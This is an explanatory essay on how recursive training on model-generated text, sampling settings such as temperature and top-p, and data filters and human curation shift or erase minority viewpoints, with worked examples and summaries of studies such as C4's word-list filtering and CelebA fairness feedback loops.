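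The team tested the prediction on Meta's language model Llama 2, using about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. The model wrote the last 32 tokens of each passage with top-p and temperature both at 0.9, and the next model trained on those endings. Extra training data helped less when a model had generated it, and text from the second round was markedly less useful than text from the first. In a separate test, small networks trained on generated answers to find greatest common divisors failed to master some divisors that a network trained on correct answers had learned.

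These results concern prediction error and arithmetic. Applying the theory to opinions requires knowing whether a view lies beyond the cut-off, which depends on the alternatives. In a power law with β at 1.5, top-p at 0.9 keeps the 59 most likely outcomes and removes only those with a probability below about 1 in 1,200, so it would keep a view with a 10 per cent share. In a choice between two words, the same setting removes anything under 10 per cent.

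### When the minority has a slogan

Because sharpening acts on words and texts, a view's fate also depends on how its probability is divided among the texts that express it.

In another invented example, 90 per cent of the texts on a question express the majority view, spread evenly over 100 wordings. The other 10 per cent express the minority view, always with the same slogan. Each majority wording has a probability of 0.9 per cent, so the slogan is about eleven times as likely as any other single text. If a program squares the probabilities of whole texts, equivalent to a temperature of 0.5, the slogan's weight becomes 0.1² = 0.01 and the majority's total weight becomes 100 × 0.009² = 0.0081. The minority view's share rises from 10 to 55 per cent. After a second round it is above 99 per cent.

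Temperature preserved the ranking of the texts here, as the theorem requires, and still reversed the ranking of the views.

The same thing happens on a small scale when models answer test questions. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one idea, so a wrong answer with a single name can score highest. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, studied whole-text sharpening on reasoning and coding problems, using systems that sample several solutions and then choose the answer with the most support. Sharpening lowered scores in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 percentage points. Part of their explanation is that, as in the slogan example, a correct answer reached by several moderately likely routes can lose to a wrong answer with one very likely route.

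But the rise to 55 per cent depends on how the program sharpens. Ordinary temperature sharpens one word at a time, and Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this differs from sharpening whole texts. When the program chooses a word, it ignores how many ways the text could continue. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two-word answers. Answers that begin with one particular word, and divide evenly between two endings, together have 40 per cent of the probability at first. A temperature of 0.5 reduces their share to 31 per cent, while squaring the probabilities of whole answers reduces it to 21 per cent.

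The gap is far wider in the slogan example. The table shows how the minority's share after one round depends on where the majority's wordings begin to differ.

| How the program generates text | Majority wordings differ from the first word | Majority wordings share a first word |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5, whole texts | 55% | 55% |
| Temperature 0.5, word by word | 55% | 1.2% |
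| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Five-way beam search | 100% | 100% |

If all the majority's texts open with "yes" and the slogan opens with "no", temperature applied word by word acts first on a choice between 90 and 10 per cent, and only later on the different wordings. The minority's share then falls sharply, exactly as in the yes-or-no case. Beam search keeps both openings alive and returns the slogan, because the slogan has a probability of 10 per cent and no single text that opens with "yes" has a probability above 0.9 per cent.

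In one intermediate case, the majority's texts have ten equally likely openings, each leading to ten wordings. Applying a temperature of 0.5 word by word would then leave the minority at 11 per cent, close to its original share.

The concentration of a viewpoint's wording therefore matters as well as its size. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this in general form for whole-text sharpening, which favours openings with concentrated continuations more than ordinary temperature does. Such methods could favour a small movement with a fixed creed over a large public whose members express the same view in many different ways.

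Beam search is an especially poor guide to what a model usually writes. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) illustrates why with a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which practically never happens. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) found a similar pattern in machine translation. For one pair of languages with little training data, the beam-search translation appeared among 1,000 plain samples for fewer than one in ten test sentences. If a developer trains a model on beam-search output, as in the OPT-125m experiment, the training text may present only the side of a question whose wording is most likely.

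### What temperature does to models' opinions

Survey answers come closest to the yes-or-no case, because one word or number often settles the response. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) put 193 questions from the World Values Survey to small models that either role-played particular groups or had been trained to imitate them. As the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.6, answers became less varied and less like those of real respondents, and several questions ended up with a single answer. This is the direction expected from the arithmetic, but the change was modest. The average variance, adjusted for the range of possible answers, fell from 0.078 to 0.068 for the role-playing models and from 0.112 to 0.104 for the trained ones. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also found that lower temperatures worsened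 the match with human surveys under every prompting method it tested.

Other studies found that temperature had hardly any effect. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the averages and spreads of answers from GPT, Gemini and Grok barely changed between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models for longer answers to 100 open-ended questions drawn from real users' requests. Another model extracted the opinions from each answer, and Yao measured how much they differed in meaning. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made a negligible difference. A one-sentence instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a schoolteacher, added about 2.5 times as much diversity as the best of the simple methods Yao tried, which included the higher temperature.

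One explanation is that the models' answers were already concentrated before any change in temperature. If a model already gives one answer 99 per cent of the time, lowering the temperature can do little to narrow its answers further. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) supports this explanation. Without a persona, answers fell into a few categories at every temperature, with an average entropy (a measure of spread) of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people. Giving the models a persona based on answers to another questionnaire raised the entropy to 2.01 bits with no change in temperature.

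Temperature may also change wording more than opinion. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), models simulated website users. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 did not significantly change where they clicked or how well their answers to closed questions matched those of real users, but it made their open-ended answers slightly less varied in meaning.

So real text doesn't fit either invented example neatly. Short answers resemble the yes-or-no case, with one side usually much more likely from the start. For essays, the outcome depends on whether the view is settled before or after the wording begins to vary, and none of these studies measured that. Since developers normally apply temperature word by word, I expect a minority slogan to gain much less often than the 55 per cent example suggests.

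The small effects do not rule out large proportional losses of rare views. If a view appears in 1 per cent of answers at temperature 1.0, a temperature of 0.7 would cut it to about 0.14 per cent in the yes-or-no case. The view would become about seven times rarer, but the overall distribution would change by less than one percentage point. Yao drew 20 answers per question in each of these comparisons, and a 1 per cent view would be absent from all 20 about four times in five.

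Small effects can also build up. At a temperature of 0.9, the 10 per cent view in the yes-or-no case falls only to 8 per cent in the first round, but to 0.3 per cent after nine. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, ran nine rounds of real recursive training on Wikipedia text with two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They scored texts on how little they repeated themselves, and human text scored 89. SmolLM2's first output scored 91 with plain sampling and 83 at a temperature of 0.9. By the ninth round, the score was 92 with plain sampling but 24 at a temperature of 0.9. With top-p at 0.95, it ended at 47.

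The score measures repetition, not opinion. With plain sampling, GPT-2's texts stayed varied, but a measure of how closely they resembled human writing fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. For SmolLM2, the same measure fell only from 91 to 84. Plain sampling removes the push towards likely words but not the errors a model makes in learning its training text, and a weak model can make many.

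## Filters and fitting errors that treat views unequally

Sharpening lowers the share of whichever view is already less likely, but a filter can lower the share of any view, common or rare. Developers discard much of the text they collect or generate before training, using word lists, classifiers, human ratings or another model's scores to choose what to keep. If they keep one view's texts less often than the rest, its share falls even when the next model copies the remaining texts perfectly. A model can also treat views unequally as it learns, by failing to distinguish a small group of texts from a larger one.

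### How selection changes a share

Let p be a view's share of the texts on a question, and w the fraction of the view's texts that a filter keeps. After filtering, the view's share is:

p' = p × w ÷ (the average of w over all the texts)

Suppose a filter keeps 80 per cent of the majority's texts and 64 per cent of the texts from a 10 per cent minority. It keeps 78.4 per cent of all the texts, and the minority's share falls to 0.1 × 0.64 ÷ 0.784, or 8.2 per cent. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so that share would be the same if the filter kept 10 per cent of the majority's texts and 8 per cent of the minority's.

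That ratio is 0.8, and each round multiplies the minority's odds by it. The table shows what happens to a view that starts at 10 per cent and passes through the same filter every round, assuming exact learning and samples so large that chance doesn't matter.

| How often the filter keeps the view's texts, relative to the rest | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 5.3% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
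| 0.8 times | 8.2% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.95 times | 9.5% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| 1.25 times | 12% | 25% | 51% |

The same ratio would shrink a majority view too. If a filter kept a 90 per cent view's texts 0.8 times as often as the other side's, the view would fall to 49 per cent after ten rounds. Chance has a much smaller effect, typically moving a 10 per cent view by only about 3 percentage points in ten rounds of 1,000 texts each.

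The ratio may change between rounds, though. Suppose a fifth of the minority's texts contain a word on a banned list and none of the majority's do. The first round of filtering cuts the minority's share to 8.2 per cent. If the next model never learns the word, all of its texts pass, and the share stays at 8.2 per cent instead of falling to 1.2. The minority loses only the texts that contained the word. But if raters mark down every text that takes one side, that side keeps losing share in every round they rate.

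### What a list of banned words removed

The best-documented filter of this kind helped produce C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web pages used to train the language model T5. The filter deleted every page containing any word on a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

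*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of the corpus with and without this step. The list cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million and removed about a fifth of the tokens. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31 per cent fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The team couldn't identify the pages' authors, so they used a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to sort the pages by dialect. The list had removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets may misjudge some web pages, but the gap is very large.

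In terms of the formula, the list kept pages in African American English about 0.62 times as often as White-aligned ones. These pages made up 0.07 per cent of the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply a share of only about 0.11 per cent before the list was applied. Most of the scarcity therefore came from the web itself or from other cleaning steps. Still, 0.07 per cent of 365 million pages is roughly 250,000 pages, which is far from a statistical tail. The list removed two-fifths of the dialect's pages because of the words in them.

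Dodge and colleagues measured the list's effect on dialects and topics, and its effect on a view could be much smaller. Suppose a tenth of the texts on a question express a minority view, a fifth of those are in African American English, and all the other texts are in White-aligned English. The list would lower the view's share only from 10 to 9.3 per cent.

A word list is more likely to delete views that are hard to state without a listed word. Of the identity terms the team checked, words for sexual orientations were most strongly associated with deletion, and the deleted pages included discussions of laws on same-sex marriage. But people on both sides of that debate use the same words, so a list could delete much of the debate without changing each side's share of what remains.

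Other filters can have the opposite effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on the same samples of web text and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. The C4 list removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. A quality filter keeps pages that resemble a trusted collection, in this case pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It removed 33.1 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 44.6 per cent of those of Western men. By their figures, it would have raised women's share of all mentions from about 21 to 25 per cent.

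Even so, quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on the same Reddit-based collection tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

Some automatic filters come closer to judging opinions. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares four filters for training data with three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Two students read 500 sentences and said which they would remove. For 54 sentences, one reason given for keeping the text was that removing it would lose a political viewpoint. One of these sentences was an accusation that the Democratic Party was using asylum to bring in foreigners as part of a voter drive. None of the four training filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did.

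A developer who used one of those guardrails to screen generated training text might therefore remove a view that millions of people hold. The figures don't show how often this would happen, because the team chose the 500 sentences to include many on which the systems disagreed.

### Training on what people choose

People also select from the text and images that models produce. The image service Midjourney shows users four pictures for each request, and they pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset for training image models, contains the pictures they picked.

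Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when each new model trains on such choices. In their theory, a person sees K samples and chooses one, with probabilities in proportion to e^r, where r is a score for how much people like the sample. When K is very large:

p'(sample) = p(sample) × e^r ÷ (the average of e^r)

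This is the selection formula with e^r in place of w. A smaller K weakens the effect. If a view has a 10 per cent share and e^r for its texts is 0.8 times that for other texts, one round lowers the share to 8.2 per cent when K is very large, 8.6 per cent when K is 4, and 9.0 per cent when K is 2.

Ferbach and colleagues show that, for very large K, repeated rounds of choosing have the same effect as tuning a model with rewards and a penalty for moving away from the original model. After t rounds, the penalty is t times weaker than after one. People could therefore tune future models just by sharing the outputs they like, without anyone planning it.

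They also prove that if developers add no other data, this process ends with all the probability on the best-liked samples that the first model could produce, in their original proportions to one another. Two views would both survive if their most popular texts tied for best-liked, but a view with no text in that group would disappear, however common it had been.

A view can therefore lose share in the first few rounds and still grow later. Suppose a view starts with 10 per cent of the texts. People always keep the most popular fifth of its texts and keep the rest half the time, while they keep every majority text 80 per cent of the time. The view's share falls to about 6 per cent after three rounds but rises to 66 per cent after twenty. By then almost all its texts descend from the popular fifth.

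The team tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten equally common classes. In each round, the current model generated 50,000 pictures and a simulated user picked 2,500 using scores from an image classifier. When the score was the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes took over the output within ten rounds. The classes that disappeared had been as common as aeroplanes in the original data.

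In a second test, the score was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class. Although this score was not designed to favour any class, the class proportions became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. An essay-quality score could likewise make the proportions of opinions more unequal if it tended to be higher for one side's usual style.

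Real raters also disagree with one another, and what they see can change what they like. *The Alignment Game* (2025) analyses a loop in which a model's owner selects first and the public selects from what is left. The loop ends in a narrow consensus, a lowest-common-denominator compromise or a refinement led by the owner, depending on how far their preferences differ. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model and identifies drifting preferences and collapsing diversity as risks. In either case, whether a view survives depends on who selects and in what order, as well as on how many texts express it.

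### Filtering against an incomplete reference

Many filters compare generated material with a collection of real examples. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, by Qiao, Du and colleagues, examines what happens when that collection covers only part of the real data. For example, a hospital may be able to check generated records only against those of its own patients.

In their mathematical model, a developer fits a bell curve to some data, generates samples, keeps the fraction closest to a target, adds these to all the earlier data and fits a new curve. They prove that, as this repeats, the mean moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero. The original data stay in the pool but become an ever smaller part of it. Without the selection, keeping the earlier data would preserve some of the original variance.

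They also prove that the variance shrinks at least roughly as fast as t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds and ψ depends on how much the selection narrows each batch. If ψ were 0.5 and the variance followed this curve exactly, it would fall to half its first-round value by round 4 and a tenth by round 100, so most of the absolute loss would come early.

The proof assumes a single target. A filter that accepted good examples of several different views would do less damage.

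In experiments with image generators, the team produced four times as many pictures as they needed and kept a quarter of them. When they kept those closest to the average of a reference set that contained only aeroplanes, the mix of classes quickly narrowed towards aeroplanes. They then gave ten simulated organizations uneven slices of the real data. They tested three existing filters and two methods of their own, which combine information from all ten organizations without sharing the raw pictures. The table shows recall after ten rounds. Recall measures how much of the real pictures' variety the generated ones cover.

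| How the team chose pictures | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | STL-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Three filters with uneven references | 0.35 to 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.58 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Two methods that combine the references | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.63 to 0.71 | 0.62 to 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, all three filters preserved less variety than random choice, although the difference was very small for one of them. On the other two collections they did as well or better, and on faces they did much better. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that filtering with even a biased reference keeps their basic features. The filters also reduced the damage when the references were representative. An incomplete reference can therefore speed up collapse, but it doesn't always.

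The same could happen to opinions. If a developer kept only the generated essays that most resembled newspaper editorials, a view that editors rarely print would become rarer, even if it was common elsewhere. If a Deaf organization instead kept the essays that most resembled its own newsletters, the view that deafness is not a defect would become more common.

### One bell curve for two groups

A model can distort the shares of views even when nobody filters anything and the data are unlimited. Suppose texts on a question lie along a scale of opinion. Nine-tenths of them cluster around 0 and one-tenth around 4, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. A developer fits a single bell curve to all of them. The best fit has the same mean and variance as the data:

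mean = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4

variance = 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4² = 2.44

The curve therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.56. It has one peak, close to the majority's, and no bump where the minority's peak used to be.

| Position on the scale | Original texts | Texts from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 76% | 65% |
| Between 1 and 3 | 16% | 30% |
| Above 3 | 8.5% | 4.8% |

In one round, the region where most of the minority's texts lie loses 44 per cent of its probability, while the majority's side loses 14 per cent. The probability of the middle, where few people's opinions had been, nearly doubles. The curve also puts more than 6 per cent of texts below −2, up from 2 per cent, so it overstates how common extreme positions are on the majority's side.

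With unlimited data, later rounds add no further error, because one bell curve can reproduce another exactly. The error also occurs with larger minorities: if the minority had 40 per cent of the texts, the probability above 3 would still fall from 34 to 26 per cent. Fitting two bell curves instead of one would prevent the loss at either size.

### When a language model might merge two views

A large language model is far more flexible than a bell curve. It can learn thousands of separate positions and produce opposite essays from prompts that differ by one word, so a well-trained model doesn't have to average two familiar views. A model is more likely to merge two views when it is small, when its training data contain few examples of one of them, or when the views use nearly the same vocabulary. Arguments for abolishing prisons and for reforming them, for instance, may share most of their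 sentences.

The training objective also does little to make a model separate a small view from a larger one, because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose 1 per cent of the texts on a question express a minority view, and a model gives every token in them 20 per cent less probability than it could, perhaps because it treats them as odd versions of the majority's texts. Its perplexity on all the texts about the question is then only about 0.2 per cent higher than necessary. Rarity therefore matters here even when a view is common enough to appear in a sample.

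The evidence for such merging in language models is indirect. Jarvis and colleagues cite studies in which bias increased when researchers compressed a model, for instance by deleting some of its connections or training a smaller model to imitate it. A compressed model has less capacity, which could well lead to more merging, but bias also has other causes. They also cite research on iterated learning, in which each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's output. In experiments and theoretical models, learners can lose distinctions between closely related things unless something outside the process preserves them.

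Drayson and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 showed that learning errors can accumulate in a weak model, but the team didn't check whether opposing positions had merged. The hedged model-written essays in Kim and colleagues' study could be the result of two views blurring into a compromise, or of companies training chatbots to be tactful. A more direct test would count the texts that fall between two known positions, which should multiply if the views are merging but not if one is only losing share.

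Under both mechanisms, whether a view's share grows or shrinks depends mainly on how the filter or the model treats its texts. A view that starts at 40 per cent of the texts falls to 6.7 per cent in ten rounds if a filter keeps its texts 0.8 times as often as the rest. A view that starts at 0.1 per cent grows to about 0.9 per cent in the same ten rounds if the filter keeps its texts 1.25 times as often as the rest and the first sample contains any of them.

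## What keeping human text in the training data changes

In the calculations so far, the loops contained no human text after the first round. Developers rarely train models this way, since they still have the text they collected earlier and can usually collect more. Adding human text moves a view's share back towards how often people express it.

Researchers have studied three main arrangements. Under replacement, each model trains only on text from the model before it. Under accumulation, developers keep the original human text and add every model's output to it, so the share of human text keeps shrinking. In the third, fresh human text makes up a fixed fraction of the training data in every round.

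### Replacement and accumulation

Under replacement, chance alone eventually gives one outcome all the probability. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed how much accumulation changes. They analysed linear regression, where each model fits a simple formula to noisy data and the next model learns from its predictions with new noise added. Earlier work had proved that under replacement the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under accumulation, they proved:

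error after n rounds = error after the first round × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Round i supplies only 1/i of the pool, so its noise moves the fit 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of 1/i² over all rounds never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Error, as a multiple of the first round's | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 |
| Replacement, with more generated data each round | 2.9 | 5.2 |
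| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 |

In the middle row, each model trains on as much data as it would under accumulation, but all of it comes from the previous model. The error grows slowly but without limit, so the amount of data doesn't explain all of accumulation's benefit.

The team also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation, at temperatures of both 0.3 and 1.0. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about the variety of human writing.

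Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same contrast in other settings, including the fine-tuning of Google's Gemma 2 models. They also proved that when one repeatedly fits a bell curve to accumulating data, with n samples per round, the expected variance no longer shrinks to zero. It settles at this fraction of the original:

sin(π/√n) ÷ (π/√n)

Under neutral resampling, where only chance changes the shares, the same formula gives the expected value of p(1 − p) relative to its original value for a view with share p. If the pool starts with 1,000 human texts on a question and gains 1,000 generated ones each round, a 10 per cent view stays at 10 per cent with a typical error of about 1.2 points, however long the loop runs. The first human sample alone would have a typical error of about 0.95 points. A 0.1 per cent view is much less secure, because its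 typical error of 0.13 points is larger than its share.

Training on a growing pool also takes more computing power, so Kazdan and colleagues tested models that each trained on a fixed-size sample from the pool. The models' error was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. In a similar simulation by Seddik and colleagues, each model trained on only ten samples, yet a single outcome replaced all the others in just one of 100 runs of 500 rounds. When the samples came only from the most recent few models, one outcome eventually always replaced all the others.

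These results depend on how well the models learn. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that accumulation can prevent collapse for a broad class of statistical models, even as the fraction of human data shrinks towards zero. They also constructed cases outside that class where collapse is arbitrarily fast, even though the original data stay in the training set.

### Fresh human text in every round

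Suppose a fraction g of each round's M texts is fresh human writing, in which a view has share p0. Under neutral resampling with no older text kept, the view's share fluctuates around p0, with a long-run variance of:

p0(1 − p0)/M ÷ [1 − (1 − g)² × (1 − 1/M)]

If each round has 1,000 texts and 10 per cent of them are human-written, a view that starts at 10 per cent stays there, give or take about 2.2 points, for as long as the loop runs. Without human text, the spread already reaches 3 points after ten rounds.

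Very rare views still disappear from the training data at times, but human text keeps bringing them back. Human text expressing a 0.1 per cent view would arrive only about once in ten rounds, and in the long run the view would be missing from roughly two-thirds of the training sets.

How well human text reintroduces lost views depends on how fresh the text is. If a developer reuses the same 100 human texts every round, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them expresses a given view found in 1 per cent of human texts. In that case, the human text can never reintroduce it. A large archive makes such gaps less likely, but an archive from 2020 does not include positions people first took in 2025.

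Theoretical guarantees differ on how much human text is enough. Seddik and colleagues studied a loop that reuses the original human data alongside the latest model's output. To guarantee that the model's probabilities for all possible next words stay close to those of the first model, their theorem requires the generated part to be exponentially smaller than the human part. This is a sufficient condition, and the calculation above allows a far larger share of generated text when the concern is a single view.

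Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, combined accumulation with fresh data. In their model, a developer repeatedly fits a bell curve to everything collected so far, without knowing which samples are real. They proved that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when this sum grows without limit:

the sum over all rounds of (real fraction of the new batch) × (new batch ÷ whole pool)

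Any fixed fraction of real data above zero satisfies the condition. If batches are equal in size, a fraction that falls as slowly as 1/log t, where t is the round, also satisfies it, but one that falls like 1/√t doesn't. Convergence can still be extremely slow. When more than half of each batch is generated, the estimated mean improves more slowly than it could with real data alone. When only a tenth of each batch is real, the number of rounds has to grow about 32-fold to halve the estimate's mean squared error.

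Developers who can identify the human text can give it extra weight. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, worked out the best weights for training loops that combine fresh real data with the previous model's output and discard everything older. When the two parts are equally large, the real data should get about 62 per cent of the weight, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Under neutral resampling, this would make the variance of a view's share about 38 per cent lower than using each round's human text alone, because the generated text carries information from earlier human samples. But the weighting requires a reliable way to tell human from generated text, which Turgeman and Tirer consider unrealistic.

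### When the loop is biased

If developers generate text in a way that favours the majority, human text pulls a view's share up while the generation method pushes it down. The share settles where the two balance:

p = (1 − g) × f(p) + g × p0

p is the view's share of the training text, and f(p) is its share of the text that the resulting model generates. In the yes-or-no case at a temperature of 0.7, f raises the view's odds to the power 1/0.7. The table illustrates the case of a view that starts at 10 per cent and makes up 10 per cent of the human text in every round. It assumes exact learning and samples so large that chance doesn't matter.

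| Human text in each round | View's share of the training text | View's share of the generated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.17% |
| 25% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 9.4% | 3.8% |

With 10 per cent human text, the view's share of the training text falls to 4.7 per cent in the first round and 2.2 per cent in the second, and is close to its final 1.2 per cent by the fourth. The human text keeps the view from disappearing, but it also supplies nearly all of what remains. It makes up a tenth of the training data and a tenth of it expresses the view, so it contributes 1 of the 1.2 percentage points. Readers of the generated text would meet the view in about one of every 600 texts.

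Top-p sampling at 0.9 makes the difference larger because it cuts this view off entirely. The view would keep a 1 per cent share of the training text for ever, but no generated text would express it.

Larger minority views also shrink. A view that starts at 40 per cent of the training text falls to about 5.5 per cent if a tenth of the text is human, and to 34 per cent if half is.

The relevant g is the human fraction of the texts on the question, which may be much lower than the human fraction of the whole corpus. If a filter halves the view's share of that human text before training, it also halves g × p0, the minimum that human text guarantees.

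Accumulation doesn't remove the bias either. If the pool starts as human text alone and each round adds a batch the same size as the original, generated at a temperature of 0.7, the 10 per cent view falls to 2.2 per cent of the pool after ten rounds and about 0.3 per cent after 100. All the original human texts remain, but they make up a tiny part of what the next model learns from. If a tenth of each new batch is fresh human text, the view's share falls more slowly towards the same 1.2 per cent as before. Giving human text the golden-ratio weight helps more, but the view still settles at about 7 per cent.

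Human text can restore the view's share once the bias stops. If the developer switches to a temperature of 1 and keeps adding 10 per cent fresh human text, each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The share would climb from 1.2 per cent back to about 7 per cent in ten rounds, or in two rounds if half the text were human.

### What average error says about a small view

Most of the reassuring results concern a model's average error on real data, which depends mainly on common material. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast this with tail risk, the average error on rare real data, which can rise while the overall average stays steady.

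Suppose one word in a 200-token text determines which side it takes, and the model predicts everything else as well as before. If the 10 per cent view falls to 1.2 per cent, as in the table, perplexity on human text about the question rises only from 34 to about 34.02, which hardly any developer would notice.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar in their own work when they trained image generators on photographs of faces. Under replacement, the models ended up drawing essentially one face. Under accumulation, error rose much more slowly, a clear success by the measure they were using. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The team judged this from sample pictures and didn't count the features.

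The bounded error in these results also limits how much a model can lose, if error is measured in the usual way for language models. That measure becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to something people write, so a finite error rules out complete erasure, at least for any view that appears in the test data.

But the protection is much weaker for small views. Suppose a developer measures error as the average negative natural log probability of the deciding word alone, and finds that this error has risen by no more than 0.13. A 10 per cent view can't have fallen below about 1.2 per cent, but a 1 per cent view could have fallen to less than one in 100 million. If the developer measures perplexity on whole texts instead, even a 1 per cent rise could mean that the 10 per cent view has almost disappeared, if the whole rise came from that one word.

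Researchers disagree about what counts as collapse, which makes the reassurance sound broader than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues in which error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because error had risen, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it wasn't, because error had stopped rising. A third group defines collapse by how much a model gains from more data. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes their finding that synthetic data can stop further improvement even when it makes up only 0.1 per cent of the training data. All of these definitions rest on average error, so a minority viewpoint could disappear or survive under any of them.

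Schaeffer and colleagues expect that average error won't grow without limit in realistic conditions, but that models will lose some of the real data's tails and modes. They don't know how much models will lose or how quickly. As of 2025, they knew of nobody who had worked out how replacement and accumulation affect collapse by any measure other than average error.

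## What experiments on groups and political slant have found

Average error reveals little about which material disappears, so a few teams have studied groups and opinions directly. They have tracked the share of men and women in generated pictures, how a model treats biographies of each sex, its political slant, and beliefs that the researchers planted in it.

### The men who vanished from CelebA

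In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) reported the "complete erasure of the minoritized group" from a series of generated faces, which is the result closest to the popular claim. Shumailov and Papernot also worked on the paper that made model collapse famous.

The faces came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labeled by sex and by whether the person looks attractive. The team trained an image generator on the photographs, trained a second generator on the first one's pictures, and continued this way for five to ten rounds. In the main version, they added no real photographs after the start. Alongside the generators, they trained a series of classifiers to predict attractiveness, each on labels assigned by the previous one. In every round, they generated 1,000 pictures and sorted them by sex using a separate classifier trained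 on the original photographs.

The erased group was men, who made up 41.9 per cent of the training photographs (about 68,000 of 162,000), so they were far from the tail. Chance can't explain their disappearance either. Even if each generator had learned from only 1,000 pictures, ten rounds of neutral resampling would typically have moved their share by only about 5 percentage points.

The word "minoritized" makes the result sound closer to the popular claim than it is. Wyllie and colleagues use it for a group of any size that a model's behaviour puts at a disadvantage. They say they treated women as the "majoritized" group in CelebA because the loop converged on women, so the group that vanished was minoritized by definition.

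They also report that accuracy fell by 15 per cent in this experiment. But the classifiers performed close to chance from the first round, because the first generator had already produced far too few faces that the label classifier marked as attractive. The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about men in particular.

The most likely cause is a bias in the generators. They were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress each picture into a short code and rebuild it, and they tend to produce blurred averages. In the team's experiments with handwritten digits, after many rounds the generator drew something like an 8, or like all ten digits on top of one another. Fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks merges groups in the same way. If the faces merged similarly, the final pictures showed roughly one face, which the classifier labeled as a woman's.

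### Which side won

The same study allows a rough test of whether the smaller side usually loses. The digits came from two collections, MNIST (handwriting) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and the team coloured them red or green to make two artificial groups. A fourth collection, FairFace, contains photographs of ordinary people, balanced by race and roughly by sex.

| Collection | Category | Share of the originals | After repeated training |
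|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Men | 41.9% | 0% |
| CelebA | Faces labelled attractive | 51.3% | Lost to "unattractive" |
| FairFace | Women | 46.9% | Held or grew |
| House numbers | Digits 0 to 4 | 60.7% | Grew |
| Handwritten digits | Digits 5 to 9 | 50% | About 80% |

The larger group gained share in two of the four uneven cases. In the other two, attractive faces lost share despite being a narrow majority, and the share of women in FairFace did not shrink although they were the smaller group. The handwritten digits were evenly split at first, and the high digits came to dominate because the merged shape happened to look like an 8. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which category will dominate.

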